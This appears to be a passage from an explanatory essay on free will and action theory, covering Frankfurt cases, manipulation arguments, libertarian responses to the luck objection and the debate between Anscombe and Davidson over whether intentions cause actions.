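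Not every compatibilist accepts Frankfurt's argument, even though it would support their position. Kadri Vihvelin thinks that people in a deterministic world often could have done otherwise. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, she writes that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view.

The dilemma does seem to show that libertarians need not accept Frankfurt's case as a proof. But it does less to weaken his underlying idea, that a fact is a poor excuse for Ana if it played no part in what she did.

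Still, this does not show that determinism is compatible with responsibility. The device did nothing, whereas under determinism the past and the laws of nature actually lead to her decision. Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt about alternatives and still think that determinism rules out responsibility. Responsibility then depends on how the action came about, so compatibilists who do not require alternatives need to explain what makes an agent the source of her action.

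### Wanting one's own desires

Frankfurt offered such an account in 1971. Many animals have desires, but people also have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and want not to want it. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a person's wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

He illustrated the idea with drug addicts whose craving is irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug, a force he doesn't accept as his own has moved him. The willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and would try to bring it back if it faded. He couldn't have done otherwise either, and Frankfurt even denied that his will was free, since the craving would have won whatever he wanted. But he takes the drug freely, and Frankfurt held him responsible. (Luther, who said he could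 "do no other", was in a similar position if he stood behind the conscience that compelled him.)

On this account, Ana could have been the source of her resignation in a deterministic world, even if she could not have stayed. Suppose both resentment of her manager and a desire for more independent work pushed her towards resigning. If resentment moved her to resign while she wished that it wouldn't, the action was hers only in a weak sense. If the desire for independence moved her, and after a week's thought she wanted it to, the action was fully hers.

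Frankfurt has to explain why a second-order desire should represent what Ana herself wants when her first-order desires may not, since it is only another desire. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one will need the backing of a fourth-order one. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with a desire, and the question then need not arise again. Someone might identify decisively with a desire because of hypnosis or a harsh upbringing, but Frankfurt accepted that how a person came to have her desires does not affect how freely she acts on them.

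### Responding to reasons

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Mark Ravizza looked instead at whether a person's way of deciding is sensitive to reasons. They distinguished two kinds of control with the example of a learner driver whose instructor has a second set of controls. The learner steers right, as the instructor wants. If she had begun to steer anywhere else, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right. She lacks "regulative control", the power to make the car go one way or another, but she does guide it to the right. Fischer and Ravizza thought this "guidance control" is enough for responsibility.

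Their test for guidance control starts from the mechanism that actually produced the action, which in Ana's case is her ordinary thinking about her reasons. We imagine the same mechanism operating when she has good reason to act differently, perhaps because her partner has just lost his job or her manager has offered her the independent work she wanted. Her thinking is responsive to reasons, and she passes the test, if it would recognize such reasons in an intelligible pattern and would lead her to stay in her job in at least one of these situations. A man with a compulsion to resign from every job he takes would fail, because nothing he learned would stop him from resigning.

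The device in Ana's brain doesn't affect the result. It would interfere in the imagined situations, but a different mechanism would then produce her decision, and the test is about the mechanism that produced her actual decision. Determinism doesn't affect the result either. In a deterministic world, each imagined situation would need a different past, but the test doesn't require that Ana could have been in any of them. They only show what her thinking is like, much as dropping one glass may show that another from the same set is fragile.

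A test of whether a person's way of deciding responds to reasons may be too easy to pass if one very strong reason is enough. A man whose fear of open spaces kept him from his daughter's wedding might still run out of a burning house. He would pass the test, but few people would blame him for missing the wedding. Raising the standard makes the test too hard to pass, because people who give in to ordinary temptation also ignore good reasons, and we usually blame them.

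Fischer and Ravizza added that the mechanism must be the person's own. Roughly, she must have come to see herself as an agent whose choices have effects, and as a fair target for other people's reactions to those choices. They wanted this condition to exclude people who act on a way of thinking that somebody else installed in them.

### Plum and Ernie

Manipulation arguments are the main challenge to these accounts. They start with a person who meets every compatibilist condition because someone else arranged it, and conclude that ordinary people in a deterministic world are no freer.

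In Pereboom's version, Professor Plum kills a man named White for selfish reasons. In all four cases, Plum approves of the desire he acts on, and his thinking responds to reasons.

1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain by remote stimulation. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill him.
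2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would reason in this way and make this decision.
3. Nobody programmed Plum, but he grew up in a selfish society that trained him to reason in this way.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, in which the past and the laws led him to reason in this way.

Most people feel that Plum is not responsible when scientists press a button. Pereboom argues that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, so Plum is not responsible in any of them. He thinks the best explanation is that in each case Plum's decision resulted from deterministic causes beyond his control. If Pereboom is right, Ana isn't responsible for resigning in a deterministic world either.

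Mele's zygote argument involves only one manipulated person. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants an event to happen thirty years from now. She works out from the laws and the present state of the universe exactly how to make a zygote, a fertilised egg, that will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. She makes the zygote and never interferes again. Many people think that Ernie is not responsible for what he does thirty years later. If they are right, and Ernie differs in no relevant way from people whose zygotes formed normally, then nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

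Ana could be in Ernie's position, with Diana having made her zygote so that she would one day hand in a letter of resignation. Ana would still have spent the same week thinking, with the same reasons and doubts.

### Accepting that Plum is responsible

Philosophers sort replies to these arguments into "hard-line" and "soft-line". The hard-line reply is that Plum or Ernie is responsible. Frankfurt's view commits him to saying this of nearly every manipulated person, because on that view responsibility depends only on what is going on in the person's head at about the time of the action.

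Michael McKenna has made the reply easier to accept by reversing the order of Pereboom's cases. He says an open-minded person should start with the ordinary Plum of the fourth case, without yet having a firm view on whether Plum is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, they should be equally unsure about the Plum whose brain the scientists control. This answers Pereboom only if the reader's feeling about the button is weaker than their doubts about determinism, and for many readers it isn't.

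The hard line is easier to accept in Ernie's case. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer compares Diana with two ordinary parents, John and Mary. Even if they conceived a child with specific plans for what he would do thirty years later, their plans seem irrelevant to whether he is responsible when he does it. Diana's case may also trouble people less than philosophers have supposed. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova concludes that ordinary people's intuitions do not support the zygote argument.

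Our reaction to the manipulator may also affect how we judge the victim. If the scientists are to blame for White's death, we can easily assume that Plum isn't. A case without a manipulator can check for this. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe two gentle women who wake up one day with a killer's values and then murder a neighbour. A team of psychologists changed Sally's values while she slept, and a freak electromagnetic storm changed Natalie's. Anyone who excuses Natalie can't be doing so out of anger at a manipulator.

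### Looking for a difference

On the soft-line reply, the manipulated person is not responsible, but she differs from ordinary people in a way that matters to responsibility. Sally is the easiest case for this reply, because the change in her values bypassed her own capacities for thinking about what to value. Ana, by contrast, may not have chosen her upbringing, but she has had years to question what she cares about, and the wish for independence she acted on survived that questioning.

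The first of Pereboom's cases may be open to an even stronger reply. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025), argues that direct control of this kind stops the victim from acting intentionally at all. If so, that would explain why Plum isn't responsible, and we could conclude nothing about Ana from the case.

None of this helps with Ernie, because he had no capacities to bypass when Diana designed him. For him, a soft-line reply has to rest on Diana's role. Deery and Nahmias, in *Defeating manipulation arguments*, use a theory on which a cause is something that, if changed, would change the effect. On this theory, determinism does not imply that factors outside a person explain her actions better than factors inside her, so Ana's reasons can still be the causal source of her resignation. But a manipulator who has designed someone to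 do a particular thing may explain that action better than anything in the victim does.

Deery and Nahmias have since questioned whether Diana is possible. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, they point out that she has to predict Ernie's action perfectly, and that determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone can. Because nothing travels faster than light, she could not have known about a message that a civilisation thirty light years away sent to Earth on the day she made the zygote. The message might arrive just before Ernie was due to act and keep him at home watching the news. Diana could know everything only if she stood outside the universe, which is a further assumption beyond determinism.

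A thought experiment can be useful without being physically possible, so this alone won't persuade many incompatibilists. But it raises the question of what Diana contributes. Suppose she made the zygote on a whim, with no idea what would come of it, and Ernie happened to do what she would have liked. He now looks much more like anybody else. If our doubts about him fade, they were doubts about Diana's control of him. Ana's past did not control her in that way, since it had no aim and would not have produced a different zygote to achieve one.

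Incompatibilists answer that Diana's aims can't matter so much, since Ernie's body, thoughts and choices are the same with or without them. Fischer agrees, but concludes that Ernie is responsible. The choice between believing that Ernie isn't responsible and believing that ordinary people are then depends on which belief seems more certain, and the stories alone can't settle that.

### The case for scepticism

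Manipulation arguments may be a problem for some libertarians as well as for compatibilists. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman, Paru, whose values somebody replaced overnight, as happened to Sally, but whose world is not deterministic. Given the past and the laws of nature, she may choose to kill one neighbour, choose to kill his twin, or fall unconscious. She kills the first. Many people would still not hold her responsible, though she could have chosen differently. One way out is to conclude that nobody is responsible.

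Pereboom accepts that conclusion. He thinks our actions result either from causes beyond our control or from chance that gives us no more control, so nobody deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong. He still allows other kinds of blame. Ana's colleagues could tell her that she had let them down, to mend the relationship or to make her more careful about promises.

Other sceptics think the trouble has nothing to do with determinism. Mickelson argues that the real lesson of the zygote story is that Ernie did not create himself, and that this is a matter of luck under any laws of nature. Galen Strawson gave the best-known argument of this kind:

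1. People act as they do because of the way they are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be responsible for the way she is, at least in the respects that led to it.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have brought it about by an earlier choice.
4. That choice also came from the way she then was, so she must have been responsible for that too, and so on without end.

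Nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, because nobody chose all the traits that led to their choices. Ana resigned because she cares more about independence than security. Perhaps she once decided to become more independent, but something in her already made that attractive. If we keep tracing the causes back, we reach her childhood, when she had no say in her own temperament.

Compatibilists usually reject the second step. Nobody could create herself from nothing, so they doubt that ordinary blame ever depended on it. They think it is enough that Ana understood her reasons, cared about them and could respond to other reasons. Strawson answers that responsibility may require something impossible. People who are angry with Ana about the promise don't usually think about her childhood, and if they did, some of them might be less sure that she deserved their anger.

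## Does chance make a choice free or only random?

Libertarians think Ana was free only if nothing before Sunday settled her decision. Their critics answer with an old dilemma. If earlier events determined that she would decide to resign, the decision doesn't seem to have been up to her. If they didn't, she seems to have decided by luck, which nobody controls. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) explains that van Inwagen called the second half the *Mind* argument because the journal *Mind* often published versions of it. Some supporters of the argument conclude that free will requires determinism.

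The simplest version of the argument is flawed because an undetermined event can still have causes. A cause can make its effect likely without guaranteeing it. If Ana's wish for independent work made it 90 per cent likely that she would decide to resign, that wish helped to cause her decision, even though she might have decided to stay. Modern versions of the argument allow for this and concern whether Ana controlled which of the two decisions she made.

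### A thousand replays

Van Inwagen believes in free will and thinks determinism would rule it out, yet he made the best-known argument that undetermined choices are a matter of chance. In his thought experiment, Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing determines what she will do. After she acts, God returns the universe to exactly its state just before she acted and lets it run again, a thousand times. In the figures van Inwagen imagined, which Peped quotes, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times, counting the original run. Anyone who watched the replays would come to think that what she does in the next one is a matter of chance. But the next replay starts exactly as the original did, so her original choice must have been a matter of chance too.

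Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, breaks the argument into steps. Applied to Ana, they are:

1. If her decision was undetermined, the proportion of replays in which she decides to resign would almost certainly settle at some number.
2. If it would settle at a number, that number was the probability, beforehand, that she would decide to resign.
3. If a decision has a definite probability beforehand, it is not free.

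Most critics reject the third step. A 90 per cent probability might measure how strongly Ana's reasons favoured resigning, and it is odd to think that strong reasons make her less free.

Buchak rejects the first step instead. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, under which the proportion of heads in a long series of tosses will very probably be close to the coin's probability of landing heads. The law applies only if the coin has such a probability, and the argument is supposed to prove that Alice's choice has one. Nothing in the story prevents her from lying once, then telling the truth 9 times, lying 90 times, telling the truth 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing forever between about 1/11 and 10/11. So a libertarian can say that free choices have no probability in advance. Buchak thinks physics may allow this, since quantum mechanics gives probabilities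 for the results of a measurement, and arguably none for a person's decision to make it. But a libertarian who says this has to explain why people's choices are often so easy to predict.

The replays may also be a poor test of control. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, lists three possible results. The proportion might settle somewhere between none and all, which looks like chance. Every replay might come out the same, which looks like determinism. Or the proportion might never settle, which looks merely erratic. If no result would look like control, not seeing it in the replays isn't much evidence that Alice lacked it.

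### The same past, a different decision

Mele states the problem without probabilities. He imagines Bob, who has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game. A gambler offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob thinks he ought to keep his word and tries hard to persuade himself to do so, but at noon he decides to cheat. On the usual libertarian view, he is directly responsible for that decision only if he could have done something else at noon given the same past and laws of nature. So if he is, there is a possible world in which Bob has the same character, thinks the same thoughts and tries just as hard, but decides at noon to toss the coin.

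In *Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?*, Kearns and Mele (2014) compare Bob, who decided to cheat but could have decided not to, to a machine that produces a number at random every five minutes. At noon the machine produced 31, though it could have produced 17. Kearns and Mele ask what Bob has that the machine lacks. Seth Shabo similarly argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would call free.

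The obvious answer is that Bob has reasons. He wanted the $50, which explains why he cheated, and if he had tossed the coin on time, his moral scruples would have explained that. McCall and Lowe describe Jane, whose case is close to Ana's. With a friend's help, Jane spends a long time weighing two possible holidays, taking into account her fear of rattlesnakes and her love of snorkelling. Either holiday remains physically possible until she phones her travel agent, but she makes a considered choice, which McCall and Lowe call "the antithesis of tossing a coin".

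This shows that an undetermined choice can be intelligent, but it is less helpful in explaining why Jane chose one holiday rather than the other, since her counterpart weighed the reasons just as she did. If the weights favoured the beach, a counterpart who went camping would have acted against her own careful judgement. If the reasons for each holiday weighed the same, they don't explain why she chose one over the other. Some libertarians accept that nothing explains this and deny that control requires an explanation. Others think it is enough that her reasons for the holiday she chose made that choice more probable.

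Fischer offered libertarians a different defence. Suppose John is about to choose to raise his hand, and a random machine has an even chance of doing nothing or stimulating his brain to make him choose not to. It does nothing, and he raises his hand. It is luck that the machine did nothing, but that doesn't seem to make John any less responsible. Kearns and Mele answer that the machine needs time to work, perhaps ten milliseconds. Once it is too late for the machine to act, either John's choice is already determined, in which case a typical libertarian won't call it free, or it is still open, and the original question still applies. They don't claim to have refuted libertarianism. Mele compares his question to asking believers why a good God would allow suffering, since both ask for an explanation.

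### Two efforts at once

In the most widely discussed explanation, Robert Kane (2009) argues that free will requires the power to be the ultimate originator of at least some of one's own ends. He allows that a free act can be determined by the person's character, as long as some of the earlier choices that helped to form that character were undetermined. He calls these choices self-forming actions, and thinks they occur when a person is torn between options.

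In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman hurrying to a meeting important to her career sees an assault in an alley. She believes she should stop and call for help, but her ambition tempts her to go on. She tries to resist the temptation, and it is undetermined whether she will succeed. Kane compares her to a man who tries to break a glass table by hitting it. Even if it is a matter of chance whether the glass breaks, he is responsible if it does, because he was trying to break it.

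The comparison works well if she stops to help. But if she goes on to her meeting, her effort has failed, and it is unclear why the result is her doing. So Kane proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one to choose to help and one to choose to go on. Chance makes each effort less certain to succeed, but whichever choice she makes, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do. On Kane's account, her choice also settles which reason she most wants to act on.

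Leigh Vicens objects that it is irrational to try to make two choices that one knows to be incompatible, and that it is hard to say what an effort to form a particular intention would be. *Kane is Not Able* calls such criticisms "devastating". People do try to make up their minds, but trying to decide to resign is different, because someone who is trying to do that seems to have decided already. Kane later gave up the idea that the efforts to make the two choices are symmetrical.

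A deeper difficulty is that the businesswoman's efforts can make her choice free only if the efforts are free, just as the man is responsible for the broken table only if he hit it freely. Kane says her efforts are free, partly because her earlier free choices shaped her motives, but that explanation can't apply to her first free choices. He and Mele both reply that people make their first free choices as small children, who are only slightly responsible for them. It seems wrong to give a boy no credit for deciding not to snatch his sister's toy just because he might have snatched it. Responsibility could then build up as people's choices shape the odds of their later ones. This is a sensible account of growing up, but it reduces the luck at the start without explaining how the boy controls it.

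Kane also denies that Ana and her counterpart could have made exactly the same effort, because he thinks an effort of will has no exact strength, much as a particle in quantum mechanics may have no exact position. His critics answer that the two efforts could still be as alike as two inexact efforts can be, and the puzzle would remain.

### Chance in what comes to mind

Other philosophers put the chance earlier, in which thoughts occur to a person while she is deliberating. On these two-stage models, her judgement of those thoughts may then determine her decision. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, sketched a model of this kind in 1978, and Mele developed one in 1995, though Mele doesn't endorse libertarianism. Suppose that during her week of thought Ana happened to remember an old colleague who had thrived after leaving. The memory tipped her judgement towards resigning, and she decided to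 resign. It might not have come to her, and then she would have stayed.

If God replayed Sunday from the moment Ana had finished weighing her reasons, she would decide to resign every time, but if God replayed the whole week, her decision would vary with what came to mind. In this model, her decision therefore depends on the judgement before it. She also loses little control, because Mele limits the chance to thoughts whose arrival she wouldn't control even in a deterministic world.

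But libertarians have trouble saying what she gains. She didn't choose to have the memory, and once it had come and she had made her judgement, no other decision was possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* points out that a libertarian who accepts this model has to drop principles like Beta, on which the consequence argument relies. It is then hard to see why determinism would threaten free will. Laura Ekstrom once defended a model that placed the chance in how people form their preferences, but she has since criticised it and moved the chance to the decision.

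### The person as the cause

All these theories explain Ana's decision by events and states, such as a memory, a wish or an effort. Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, and Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor more recently, held that the person herself causes a free decision. On this view, known as agent causation, Ana's causing her decision can't be reduced to an event or state within her causing it. A person isn't an event, so nothing can cause a person in the way that one event causes another. The person is the origin of what she does, and Chisholm compared her to an unmoved mover.

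This directly answers Mele's question. Ana caused a decision to resign, her counterpart caused a decision to stay, and each determined for herself which it would be. But the question arises again, because nothing in the past explains why Ana caused one decision and her counterpart the other. Notes from the University of Notre Dame make the same point with replays of Alice's choice. Just before replay number 5,087, it seems random whether Alice will cause the brain event that leads to lying or the one that leads to telling the truth, and if it is random then, it was also random the first time.

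An agent causalist can reply that this begs the question, because control is just a person's causing her own decision. I don't see how the replays alone could refute that. But the theory lacks an independent reason to believe that such causing exists, and that it amounts to control rather than merely being called control.

The theory must also explain how a person can act for reasons. O'Connor says that Ana resigned out of a desire for independence if she had the desire beforehand and caused in herself an intention to resign in order to satisfy it. The desire itself need not have caused anything. Critics object that a desire helps to explain a decision only if it is one of the causes, just as dry brush helps to explain why lightning started a fire only because the dryness was itself a cause. Randolph Clarke therefore proposed that a free decision is caused both by the person and by her recognition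 of her reasons. That recognition makes the decision possible without guaranteeing it.

Many philosophers find it strange to suppose that people cause things in a way that nothing else in nature does. Some defenders of agent causation now answer that all substances cause things in this way, so that it is fundamentally the water, not an event involving the water, that dissolves the sugar. This makes agent causation less mysterious but also less special. Electrons would then also originate what they do without being determined to, and few people think electrons have free will. The difference would have to be that people act for purposes.

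### Actions that nothing causes

Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann concluded, more radically, from the luck objection that a free action must have no cause. Ginet thinks that if earlier events caused Ana's decision, even by chance, then those events or chance settled it and she didn't. On his view, her decision is an action because it seems to her as if she were directly making it happen.

Ginet allows that someone could stimulate a person's brain to produce an event that feels to her like acting, though she would hardly be in control. McCann adds that a decision is by nature spontaneous and intentional, and that nothing more basic explains this. A reader may feel that this still doesn't explain what control is.

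It is also hard to say why somebody acted if reasons don't cause actions. Suppose a woman enters a friend's room while he is asleep, wanting both to fetch her glasses and to wake him for company. On Ginet's account, she goes in for the glasses if she remembers wanting them and intends her going in to satisfy that desire. But suppose only the wish for company moved her. Most philosophers think reasons cause actions, so they would say she was mistaken about why she went in. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks Ginet can say which reason a person acts on, but raises another problem. People very often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if reasons cause actions but otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence.

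### Could the chance be quantum?

Every libertarian theory needs the right kind of chance in the right place. Physicists haven't settled whether quantum mechanics involves real chance. Even if it does, random variations among huge numbers of particles usually average out, as they do in a lump of radium. Kane suggested that chaotic processes in the brain of a torn person might magnify tiny quantum uncertainties until they affected her choice. This is possible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that current knowledge of the brain gives little evidence either way. Some libertarians appeal instead to the experience of choosing, in which several options seem open. A person who feels herself falling can infer that the laws of nature permit falling, but it is doubtful that Ana could feel whether the processes in her brain were deterministic.

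Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue against the more ambitious idea that choosing is itself a purely quantum process. They assume that an agent must form a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. To compare resigning with staying, Ana needs copies of her picture of her situation, so that she can imagine both actions from the same starting point.

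Quantum mechanics forbids a general copying machine. Suppose a machine can copy a system in state X, turning it into XX, and can copy one in state Y, turning it into YY. A quantum system can also be in a combination, or superposition, aX + bY. Because quantum processes act on each part of a combination separately, the machine will turn this into

aXX + bYY,

whereas two real copies would be

(aX + bY)(aX + bY) = a²XX + abXY + abYX + b²YY.

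The two results are the same only if a or b is zero. A machine can make rough copies of an unknown state, but the more copies it makes, the worse each one is. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random guess averages 1/2, each of two copies can score 5/6, and with many copies the score falls towards 2/3. Adlam and colleagues also show that even an agent with unlimited perfect copies would fail at the last step, because no purely quantum process can always pick out the better of two actions and perform it.

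"Purely quantum" is a narrow category. It excludes the collapse that, on the usual reading, brings chance into quantum mechanics. It also excludes decoherence, through which large systems, or systems in contact with their surroundings, come to behave like ordinary objects, whose information is easy to copy. So the result doesn't show that people lack free will, or that quantum chance never affects a choice. Ana's brain could do all its modelling in the ordinary way and then let a quantum event decide whether she resigns or stays. The theorem allows this, but it is also the case in which her decision looks most random.

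Kane wanted chance to be at work throughout the effort of choosing. But people torn between two options often think of a third, and Adlam and colleagues leave this as a harder challenge to theories like his. If Ana's brain were already in a superposition of intending to resign and intending to stay, it is unclear how she could stop to consider asking for six months' leave, because she would need a new model of her situation, and so more copying.

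### Luck without chance

Compatibilists have a problem with luck too. In a deterministic world, a counterpart of Ana who chose differently could not have had exactly the same past, but the difference might have been trivial and outside her control. Perhaps a curt message from her manager arrived on Sunday morning in Ana's world and on Monday in the other. Her upbringing was also a matter of luck, as Strawson argues. Someone with a more anxious childhood, given the same job and the same reasons, might have stayed.

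Ana has had years to question what she cares about, but Neil Levy argues in *Hard Luck* (2011) that this doesn't remove the luck, because the questioning also depends on chance circumstances, such as her mood or which thoughts occur to her. He concludes that luck undermines free will whether or not determinism is true.

Compatibilists usually reply, as they do to Strawson, that Ana can be responsible without having created herself. But a libertarian can say something similar about chance, that Ana acted for her own reasons after careful thought, even if she might have decided differently. The compatibilist can reply that, in a deterministic world, nothing between her final judgement and her decision is left to luck. The libertarian will say that she needed a choice between those two points.

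## Are intentions causes of actions?

Most theories of free will assume that people's reasons and decisions help to cause what they do. Ana decided on Sunday to resign on Friday, and on Friday she resigned. Compatibilists need the assumption because they think she resigned freely only if her resignation came from her own reasoning. Capraru points out that most libertarians, though not Ginet, need it too. Around 1960 many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes of anything, though it may seem obvious that Ana's decision helped to cause her resignation. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not present Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling.

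### Explaining without causing

Most of these philosophers followed Ludwig Wittgenstein. They agreed that reasons explain actions, but thought reasons do so by making actions intelligible. A. I. Melden gave the example of a driver who raises his arm before a turn. A puzzled passenger who learns that the driver is signalling can understand the movement as part of a familiar practice, without being told of any earlier event that caused it.

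Melden also had an argument that reasons and intentions could not be causes, known as the logical-connection argument. Applied to Ana, it runs as follows:

1. A cause is distinct from its effect, so there should be no logical connection between them. (This idea comes from Hume.)
2. Ana's intention is an intention *to resign*, and nobody can say which intention it is without mentioning resigning.
3. So her intention is logically connected to her resigning, and can't be its cause.

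A spark and a fire are different, because someone who had never heard of fire could still examine the spark. Melden also feared that if desires caused people's movements, a person would have no agency and would be the "helpless victim" of whatever went on inside her.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the fullest account of intention that does not appeal to causes. In *Intention* (1957), she defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social" because it starts from what one person can ask another.

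Anscombe explained the special sense of "Why?" partly by describing the answers that reject the question. Suppose the manager asks Ana, "Why are you giving me this letter?" If Ana says "I didn't know I was", because she meant to hand over an expenses form, she did not resign intentionally. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk the body sometimes gives on the edge of sleep, or when the answer gives only evidence or a cause. Somebody who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" has given what Anscombe called a mental cause, which is not a reason. But "for no particular reason" doesn't reject the question. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* explains that Anscombe compared this answer to saying "None" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket.

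The same test separates intentions from predictions. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2009), a student says, "I am going to fail this exam." He is making a prediction if he backs this up by saying he has failed all the others, but expressing an intention if he says he wants to annoy his parents.

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man works a pump handle to send poisoned water to a house. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps to fill the house's supply, and fills it to poison the people inside. Each answer to the question "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is already doing, so there is no need to look for a separate mental event behind the movement of his arm. Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature it has at the time. She took the same view of motives, holding that "His love of truth caused him to speak" really means that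 he spoke "in that he loved the truth", which interprets his action.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe it. A plausible counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may have no idea whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. A woman walking to the fridge does know without looking that she is going there, but Speaks suggests that she knows this because she is doing it intentionally. If so, Anscombe's question may be a good way to recognise intentional actions without explaining what makes them intentional.

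### Davidson's reply

In a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), the American philosopher Donald Davidson restored the older view that reasons are causes. He began with what he called a primary reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. Ana favours anything that would give her more independence, and she believes that resigning would.

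A reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson thought the man had performed one action with four descriptions. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, and Anscombe could have accepted this whole account.

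Davidson's main argument concerns the word "because". Suppose Ana wanted more independence and also wanted to embarrass her manager, and believed that resigning would achieve both. Either reason would make her resignation intelligible, but suppose she resigned only because she wanted independence. According to Davidson, the wish for independence was her actual reason because it caused her to resign and the other wish didn't. He challenged his opponents to explain the difference another way.

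His view also explains how people can be wrong about their own reasons. A man who poisons Charles may believe he did it to save Charles pain, when he did it to get him out of the way. If reasons are causes, he is mistaken about which desire caused the act.

Davidson answered the logical-connection argument by distinguishing events from descriptions of them. Two descriptions can be logically connected even when the events they describe are distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of sunburn, which by definition comes from exposure to the sun. The exposure and the burn are still distinct events, and the first causes the second. Ana's intention is also distinct from her resignation. She had it on Wednesday, and she would still have had it if the office had burned down on Thursday before she could hand in the letter. This reply seems decisive against Melden's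 argument, though it doesn't prove that intentions are causes.

Other critics objected that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want independence resign. Davidson agreed, but pointed out that we can know a rock broke a window without knowing any exact law about rocks and windows. He thought a law must exist, but that it may describe the events in quite different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's paper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, nobody expects a law about page numbers. Similarly, the laws that cover Ana's resignation may be only about neurons or particles, which raises the question of whether her intention makes any causal contribution of its own.

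Melden worried that if a person's actions are caused, she is a victim of those causes. Davidson thought this worry came from assuming that every cause needs somebody who does the causing. Ana's wants and beliefs are not another person pushing her around. This is a good answer to Melden, but it doesn't address the incompatibilist's worry that earlier events caused those wants and beliefs.

### Intention as a state of its own

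In 1963 Davidson thought that intentions were nothing beyond reasons and actions. On his view, when we say that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, "the intention" does not name a state or event in James. It only helps to say why he went.

This can't be right about Ana on Wednesday, when she intends to resign but has not yet done anything about it. In "Intending" (1978), Davidson considered a man who intends to build a squirrel house and may never nail two boards together. Talk of his intention can't describe an action he hasn't taken, so the intention must be a state of some kind. It would be odd if that state vanished as soon as he started work. Davidson noticed that someone writing the word "action" already intends, while writing the "a", to write the "c". He concluded that intentions are present during actions as well as before them, and that his earlier account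 had left something out.

An intention is more than a desire. A person may want to eat something sweet and also want not to eat anything poisonous, and a particular sweet may be poisonous. To have such a desire is to judge an action good in one respect. Davidson thought an intention was an "all-out" judgement that the action is desirable, given what the person believes about the future. He also denied that an intention is a belief that one will act. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to shorten the sail because it would be a shame to capsize. Although that is a good reason to shorten the sail, it isn't evidence that he will.

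Michael Bratman, a theorist of planning, added that desires don't settle what a person will do. A woman may want clean teeth and know that she has to go to the dentist to get them, yet she won't set off until she intends to go. Most causal theories therefore now put an intention between the reasons and the movement. On this view, which David Velleman named the "standard story", Ana's wish for independence and her belief about resigning cause an intention to resign, which causes her to hold out the letter.

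### The climber who lets go

In 1973, Davidson himself published the most famous difficulty for causal theories. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. He had a reason to let go, and it caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally.

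Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Adding an intention doesn't remove the problem. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil points out that the climber might first form an intention to let go at once and then lose control of his hands. Similarly, Ana might stand at the desk intending to hand over the letter, and the intention might make her so nervous that the letter slips from her fingers and lands in front of the manager. Her intention would have caused the letter to arrive, but she wouldn't have handed it in.

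The causal chain from an intention to the intended result can also take an unplanned route outside the body. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman fired intentionally, but he didn't kill intentionally. The climber's case is a more serious problem for a causal theory, because the climber has done nothing intentionally.

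### Looking for the right way

Causal theorists usually reply that an intention must cause the action "in the right way", and then try to say what that is.

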